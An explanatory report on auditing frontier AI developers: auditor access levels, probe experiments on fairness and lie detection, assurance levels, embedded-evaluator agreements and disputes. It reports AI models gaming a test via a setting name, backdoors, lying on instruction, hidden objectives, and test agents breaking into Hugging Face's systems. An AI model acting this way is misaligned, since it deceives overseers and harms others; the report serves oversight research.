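Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They propose that auditors examine the confidential evidence, publish their conclusions, and give the full report to the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's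 offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

System cards are still useful to auditors because they commit the developer to specific claims that an auditor can test, and the public can later compare those claims with the auditor's conclusions. But the claims can go out of date. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log within four weeks of publication, including new sections on other products. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions their findings depend on, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

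Some problems are visible only in the underlying records. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many of them would. When OpenAI examined the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had inferred that only one would, because the name of a test setting included "single_true". OpenAI reported the flaw and retired the test, but nobody could have discovered it from the published scores.

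## How much access different audit questions require

An auditor who could only send questions to OpenAI's model, or even one who could inspect all of its internals, would probably have missed the flaw in the protein test, because the clue was in the test transcripts. But transcripts can't establish whether a model has a dangerous skill it has never shown, so an auditor needs to examine the model itself to find out.

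### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box":

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The auditor can run a set of test questions or try to talk the model into doing something harmful.
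- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gave to each word it wrote.
- White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while it works on a particular input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access covers the information around the model, such as training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

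Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, so an auditor could have all of a developer's documents but no access to the model. Some checks don't require the model's weights. An auditor would need logs to recount the 34 flagged responses in OpenAI's card for Astra, and internal records to check when OpenAI set the threshold for its debugging test.

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and independent researchers have only black-box access.

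### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. For example, some models contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. If the trigger is a phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases.

An audit's results depend on which questions the auditor asks. A developer that knows the questions can correct its answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A black-box auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. When a dangerous request fails, the model may have refused it or the filter may have blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

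White-box access makes it easier to search for faults. An auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, while a black-box auditor has to guess. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on open models, then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can also reveal knowledge that a developer trained the model to withhold. In several studies, training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training.

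White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor may worry that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers to many sample questions. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If no classifier can use the activations to tell the groups apart, the model is less likely to treat them differently on untested questions. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect, and a classifier could fail because it is poorly made even if the activations do differ.

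Outside-the-box access can help an auditor find the cause of a problem. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. This access can also show the auditor what the developer has already tested, so the auditor can spend time on something else instead of repeating those tests.

Google argued in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Their own paper is mainly a survey of techniques. It shows that deeper access allows more kinds of tests, but it doesn't measure how much more accurate an auditor's conclusions become.

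An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025 offers more direct evidence. Teams had to discover an objective hidden in a language model. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, summarise the result:

| Team's access | Did it find the hidden objective? |
|---|---|
| Model weights and training data | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs only | No |

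This supports the case for deeper access, but the successful team had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so the result can't show which mattered. The teams may also have differed in skill. Goyal and colleagues cite another study by Avi Parrack and colleagues in which white-box methods detected deception only slightly better than black-box methods.

### How to measure what access is worth

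Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access together with two other resources, data and computing power. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to answer one audit question. They trained each probe on examples for which they already knew the right answer, then tested it on new ones. They repeated this with different amounts of each resource:

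- Model access began with the model's output. It then added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, and after that the model's hidden layers. (A model processes an input in a series of steps, or layers, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the output.) The probe saw the layer nearest the output first and worked back towards the input.
- Data meant the number of queries the auditor could make, or the number of transcripts it could study.
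- Compute meant the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

For each combination, they kept the best score from any probe design they tried. They then drew contour lines through combinations with equal scores. If a probe does as well with 1,000 queries and little access as with 100 queries and a lot of access, an auditor could trade one resource for the other. A resource doesn't help if adding more of it leaves the score unchanged.

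### Estimating a fairness gap

One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average decisions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 62 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, the gap is 12 percentage points.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 artificial cases. They rewarded some for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They used 1,155 of the classifiers to train the probes, 242 to tune them and 253 to test them. For each estimate, the probe received the classifier's responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. The probes had between 500 and 200,000 parameters.

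Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Making the probe larger reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

Deeper access helps little here because the fairness gap is measured from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them. If the lender's auditor samples 50 men and 50 women, its estimate of the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. With 5,000 of each, the standard error is about 1 point. Examining the hidden layers for the original 100 people would reveal little about everyone else. Google's preference for testing inputs and outputs is reasonable for a question like this.

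The result for compute is less general. With 100 queries, a probe had to process 5,450 numbers, and some of the smallest probes had only one or two artificial neurons in each layer. An auditor who just subtracts one approval rate from the other needs almost no compute.

### Detecting swapped answers

Another task assumed a dishonest developer. The auditor submits a loan application that the model rejects, and the developer instead sends back the model's acceptance of a similar application. If the developer does this often enough, an unfair model can look fair.

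Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task, each on 2,000 artificial cases. To make the substitutes hard to detect, they chose ones that resembled the original as closely as possible but led the model to the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe received the auditor's query and the reported response, and had to classify whether they belonged together. They trained it on between 1 and 1,400 queries per model, and it had between 500 and 100,000 parameters.

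The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more likely to be manipulated than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only the model's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50, regardless of probe size or number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is still not very reliable, though it includes probes trained on only one query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while larger probes rarely helped.

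Access matters here because an auditor cannot tell from a "yes" which application produced it. If the model was given a substitute, its hidden layers contain numbers computed from that substitute, which may not match the application the auditor sent. Access to the layer nearest the input probably helps because it contains details that are lost in later layers.

A larger sample usually reduces detection risk in a financial audit, but it did not do so for the probes that saw only decisions. Similarly, the auditor of the manufacturer with the £10 million debt could examine every invoice and still not find the letter promising to take the goods back.

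How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder method, in which the developer used the most similar application with the opposite decision and ignored the model's confidence. This tended to select borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so an auditor who saw those scores could detect the manipulation almost every time.

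A more determined developer could also invent activations to match the auditor's query. Goyal and colleagues think this would be much harder than changing a "no" to a "yes". To detect invented activations, an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to check for consistency, so data and compute could become more important again.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The probe's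 input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Goyal and colleagues gave the probes between 100 and 3,000 transcripts and between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters. The hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised AUROC by about 0.17 for probes without hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes with them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

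The benefit of full access depended on the model. With 3,000 transcripts and only the text of the replies, probes with 2,000 parameters scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. A regulator that decided from the Gemma results that auditors do not need access to hidden layers would have set the wrong rule for Mistral.

The figures for Mistral also show how an auditor might use more transcripts in place of a hidden layer. With the largest probe, 3,000 transcripts and the word probabilities gave a score of 0.883. Adding one hidden layer gave almost the same score, 0.884, with only 180 transcripts. If a developer refused to share the layer, the auditor would need almost 17 times as many transcripts to get a similar score.

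This trade doesn't work for every model. The table compares the largest number of transcripts without hidden layers with the smallest number with one:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities | 100 transcripts and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Gemma, access to the hidden layer helped the probe about as much as a 30-fold increase in transcripts. On Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts fell far short of making up for the lack of that access. Transcripts also couldn't replace it on Mistral, where the probe scored 0.961 with both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, and no probe without hidden layers came close.

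More varied data might have substituted for more of the access. The training transcripts for Mistral covered only about 300 different statements, and the first 1,800 transcripts included all of them. The rest added only more replies about the same statements.

### When more access doesn't help

Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. In some transcripts, a model falsely told a user with harmful plans that it didn't know the answer to a question. In others, it answered a multiple-choice question differently than it normally did, or gave a false description of its own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

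For the multiple-choice lies, more access sometimes made the probes worse. Moving from word probabilities to every hidden layer lowered their score from 0.57 to 0.49 on Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral. More access still helped with other lies. When models denied knowing an answer, moving from the text alone to full access raised the score from 0.41 to 0.68 on Mistral and from 0.63 to 0.87 on Qwen.

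For probes with hidden layers, increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, although scores rose in four of the eleven combinations of model and test set.

The likely reason is overfitting, where a system learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. Every lie in the training set followed an instruction to deceive. That instruction may leave a trace in the model's activations, and a probe could learn to recognise the trace instead of the lie. It would then miss lies that a model told for other reasons. A probe that uses word probabilities gets only eight numbers per reply, so it has less chance to pick up such details. On Llama, the probes performed best on lies about the model's character, where the hidden instructions could also tell the model to lie, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

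An auditor with white-box access could build one lie detector that uses the model's hidden layers and another that doesn't, then compare them on several kinds of lies. This would require more varied examples rather than deeper access to the model.

### From simulated audits to real ones

A probe answers a fixed question by a fixed method, whereas a human auditor can follow up a clue, change the test or question an engineer. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. However, many of the comparisons use the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

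The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were also tiny. Each took five numbers as input and had 865 parameters, based on its layer sizes. Mistral has about 28 million times as many. The explanation for the fairness result should hold for larger models, because a fairness gap is always defined by a model's outputs. It is less certain that swapped answers would be as easy to detect from the hidden layers of a model with billions of parameters.

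The most serious limit is that Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers. They had measured every fairness gap, swapped the responses themselves and used labelled transcripts. An auditor examining a new model doesn't have 3,000 replies with the lies already labelled. The auditor could produce labelled lies by telling the model to lie, but probes trained on such lies did badly at detecting other kinds.

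Their measure of access also leaves out the weights, fine-tuning and training data, so the experiment doesn't test much of what Casper and colleagues recommend. In practice, access and data may not be separate, because an auditor with the weights could run as many queries as its computing budget allowed. Those extra queries would help with the fairness task, even though access to the hidden layers hardly did.

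### Deeper access without a copy of the model

Developers resist white-box access partly because they fear leaks, but black-box access also carries this risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train another model to imitate it.

Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call "de facto" white-box access. The auditor writes a program to analyse the model, the program runs on the developer's computers, and the auditor receives the results but can't copy the weights. The auditor could first develop the program on a mock version of the model. The developer would still have to check the results, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers.

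An auditor could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, since it could then prepare its models for them. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software designed to protect both sides, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, an auditor's access depends largely on its contract with the developer.

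### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the developer's word | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
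|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of a model, with its chain of thought and word probabilities; some internal documents | Heavy: the auditor takes most statements at face value | Standard tests found no glaring problems in one system | Possible now; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across several departments | Partial: the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that its samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving it | The developer ran the sampled tests as described and followed its policies in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment in confidentiality and standard methods |
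| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models; all training data; detailed computing records; any relevant staff or process | Low: the auditor verifies all important claims but assumes that its monitoring works | There were no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Minimal: the auditor expects determined attempts to cheat | The developer kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

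An AAL-1 auditor might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests, which could expose a developer that had published only its best results. It would also check that the model it tested was the one customers were using.

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to detect fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most deception, though not by a developer that had tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is modeled partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement. Even an AAL-4 auditor could miss a completely new method of evasion.

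Audits at higher assurance levels cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Higher levels give auditors more access, time and documents together, but a question may require a lot of one and little of another. An AAL-1 auditor with 10,000 queries could estimate a fairness gap better than an AAL-3 auditor who made only 100. An auditor who suspects that the developer is swapping responses might get a little help from the word probabilities available at AAL-1, but would probably want the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify the access,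 data and compute for each audit objective. AAL-2 access could have been enough to find the flaw in OpenAI's protein test if the auditor's sample of logs had included that test.

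## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish

AI developers usually share private information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. A financial auditor can have a legal right to make a company's employees explain an invoice, but an evaluator of an AI developer generally has only the rights the developer has agreed to.

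METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and answered a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, so readers know that OpenAI could have blocked the report.

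Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology in five business days and received four, according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the short timetable under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. The standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told WFAE that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

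### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones, they had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

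Goyal and colleagues list three other limits. The inquiry covered seven questions the two sides had agreed on in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

An agreed list of questions makes it harder to investigate unexpected findings. If one of the seven questions leads to a problem that the other six don't cover, the researchers need OpenAI's consent to pursue it. The ban on querying the model also made it harder to work out why the agents acted as they did. Records show what a model did, but researchers who can change one detail and run the model again can test whether that detail mattered.

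OpenAI had the right to redact almost everything the researchers saw, because almost all of it was non-public. It didn't use that right to hide the scale of the incident, which the published report revealed. A developer can allow more disclosure than its contract requires, but readers can't count on this in future reports.

### "Employee-like access" and the November agreements

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". In October, METR published a proposal for assessing unreleased models. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted evaluators ideally to have the same access to code, including the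 training code, and computing systems as an employee who studied similar questions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research would assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.
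- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would review the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check models' alignment after training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour.

The table compares these agreements with the Hugging Face inquiry and Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. It draws on Goyal and colleagues, Mother Jones, thezvi and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

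| Engagement | Time | Systems and staff | Who chose the questions | Who paid | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Three people, six days | Internal records; no queries to the main model | Both sides agreed seven in advance | METR takes no fees from developers, but gets some free use of their models | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Both sides agreed four claims to test | Unclear; Apollo usually asks for a market-rate fee | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
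| METR at OpenAI (November) | Unclear | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, within that run | As in the first row | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents; approved staff | Both sides agreed the subject | Unclear | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
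| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear | Some findings, as the work proceeds |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unclear | Training, deployment and staff, with access like an employee's | Unclear | Anthropic | No settled standard |

The four agreements with OpenAI give evaluators much more time than the Hugging Face inquiry did, but let them see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. She added that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Unlike an employee, an evaluator who suspects that someone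 at OpenAI ignored a warning can't search old messages for it, and has to know that the warning exists before asking for it.

None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, as thezvi notes. Brundage and colleagues want a frontier AI audit to examine the whole organisation, but even combined, the four agreements leave out much of that.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but it can examine only one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope.

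### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff for OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly named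 a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

Both accounts could be accurate. The transcripts from one phase of one model's training could be more than six people can read in four months and still leave out most of what Apollo needs. Two of the four claims Apollo agreed to test are that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, and that models never attempted this during internal use. These claims cover everything that happened in training or internal use. To test the second, Apollo would need a record of all internal use that OpenAI had not already filtered for suspicious cases, much as an auditor looking for missing debts has to start from something other than the company's own list.

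Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. A financial auditor in that position would disclaim an opinion, and investors would probably treat this as a serious warning. The consequences for OpenAI are less clear, because no rule requires it to get a favourable report from Apollo before training or releasing a model.

### What Apollo can tell its readers

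In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it reported outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". That wording let OpenAI decide what to include. Apollo Research's agreement is more specific. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential, and calls this "meta-transparency".

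There are three points at which OpenAI can keep information from readers:

- It can withhold material from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold material merely because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
- It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.
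- It can decline to attest, or formally confirm, what an employee told Apollo. Apollo then can't publish the information unless it can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose Apollo finds that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the description of the reward scheme because competitors could copy it. Apollo can still publish its conclusion and explain that the main evidence is missing, but readers have to trust Apollo's judgement.

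The rule on employees' statements can hide more. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a planned safety test. If OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo can check the logs to see whether the test was run. If it can't see the logs either, it can't publish what she said and can report only that it asked for an attestation and OpenAI declined.

A reported refusal still gives readers some information. Imagine that evaluators want to publish 100 statements by a developer's employees, of which 10 are damaging. The developer refuses to attest those 10 and also refuses 10 harmless ones that would reveal trade secrets. Half of the refused statements are damaging, so a reader who learns of a refusal should raise their estimate of the chance that the statement was damaging from 10 to 50 per cent. If the evaluators had to keep the refusals secret, the reader would see 80 harmless statements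 and have no reason to suspect that any others had been withheld.

The refusals become less informative if the developer rejects more harmless statements. If it rejects another 30, only 10 of 50 refusals, or 20 per cent, conceal something damaging. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to refuse often and to cite confidentiality each time. The rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable will also be hard to enforce, since most unfavourable evidence at an AI developer is confidential. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for resolving disputes, which will matter most when evidence is both unfavourable and confidential.

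Apollo has a right to report the limits of its work, much as a financial auditor reports a scope limitation, but the financial auditor has a duty to do so. Future evaluators might negotiate away a right more easily than a duty. Transluce's agreement is already more restrictive, because it bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public can't test.

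### Why developers limit access, and what critics reply

Developers have real secrets to protect. Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets and personal information as the main reasons developers resist deeper access. OpenAI points out that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, but it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said evaluators were already getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

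*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker. An evaluator who discovers a way round the safeguards on biological weapons shouldn't publish it while it still works. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that the company broke its own rules, because nobody could use that to cause harm. A delay without a fixed end would also let the company block publication indefinitely.

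In response to concerns about confidentiality, Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to test their security. Apollo's staff use OpenAI's computers and may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, so OpenAI has ways to prevent leaks without withholding information from Apollo. Confidentiality is therefore a better reason to restrict what evaluators publish than what they see.

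OpenAI could fairly say that the comparison with financial auditing has limits, but those limits support filtering Slack messages or restricting who can search them, rather than excluding evaluators completely. A new training method may be worth more to a competitor than a company's ledger, and thieves could target each additional person with access. Slack would also contain private conversations and legal advice, and even a UK financial auditor has no right to legally privileged information.

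Critics of approved staff lists mainly worry that evaluators will miss what they don't know to ask about. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. If an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but that only helps if they know whom to ask for. An engineer who wants to report a problem discreetly may also give up if the company has to know first.

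Many of the critics have interests of their own. Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from a right to deeper access. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. These interests are a reason to check their conclusions. The main facts aren't in dispute, though, because OpenAI and the evaluators published many of the restrictions themselves.

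### Funding and commercial ties

Each way of paying for an evaluation creates its own pressures. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It doesn't accept payment that depends on the results, or other grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These rules stop a developer from rewarding a particular finding, but a firm that depends on fees still has a reason to keep its clients happy.

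METR avoids fees, but acknowledges that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even an unpaid evaluator cannot do its work if it loses access.

Even an evaluator that refuses payment may not control the text of its report. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final version of that summary, but OpenAI's staff had final approval over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with final approval can accept a company's factual corrections and reject changes that soften the findings.

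Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, set up under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, several evaluators argued that a firm should not evaluate a developer if it also does a lot of other business with that developer. These evaluators could compete with Accenture for this work, but their concern is sound. If a firm earned $1 million a year from evaluating a developer and $50 million from its other business with that developer, a harsh report could put the $50 million at risk.

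Financial auditing had the same conflict of interest. After the energy company Enron collapsed, having paid its auditor large consulting fees as well, Congress in 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. No similar rule covers Accenture's work for Anthropic. The two companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases about the evaluation, WFAE reports. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

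According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the developer has a reason to please it, though refusing an offer shows some independence. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

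Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that people be required to wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, which would stop a developer from shopping for the most accommodating auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts and on waiting periods, but each evaluator still has different terms.

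### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that an internal investigation had confirmed this. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

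The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company actually fired him for warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

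These accounts don't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't publicly specified what each person did, perhaps because it lacks good grounds for the dismissals or because a detailed explanation would reveal confidential information. The researchers describe their dismissals first-hand, but they can't know everything the company's investigation found.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder either way. Employees who don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired have a reason to say less to outsiders. The researchers warned of this in an open letter, which also urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. An approved list could even help the employees on it, because they can show that the company allowed the conversation, but it wouldn't help anyone else.

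Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month, but gave it less than it had asked for. Korbak saw the November terms as a sign that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise.

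### What evaluators can demand by law

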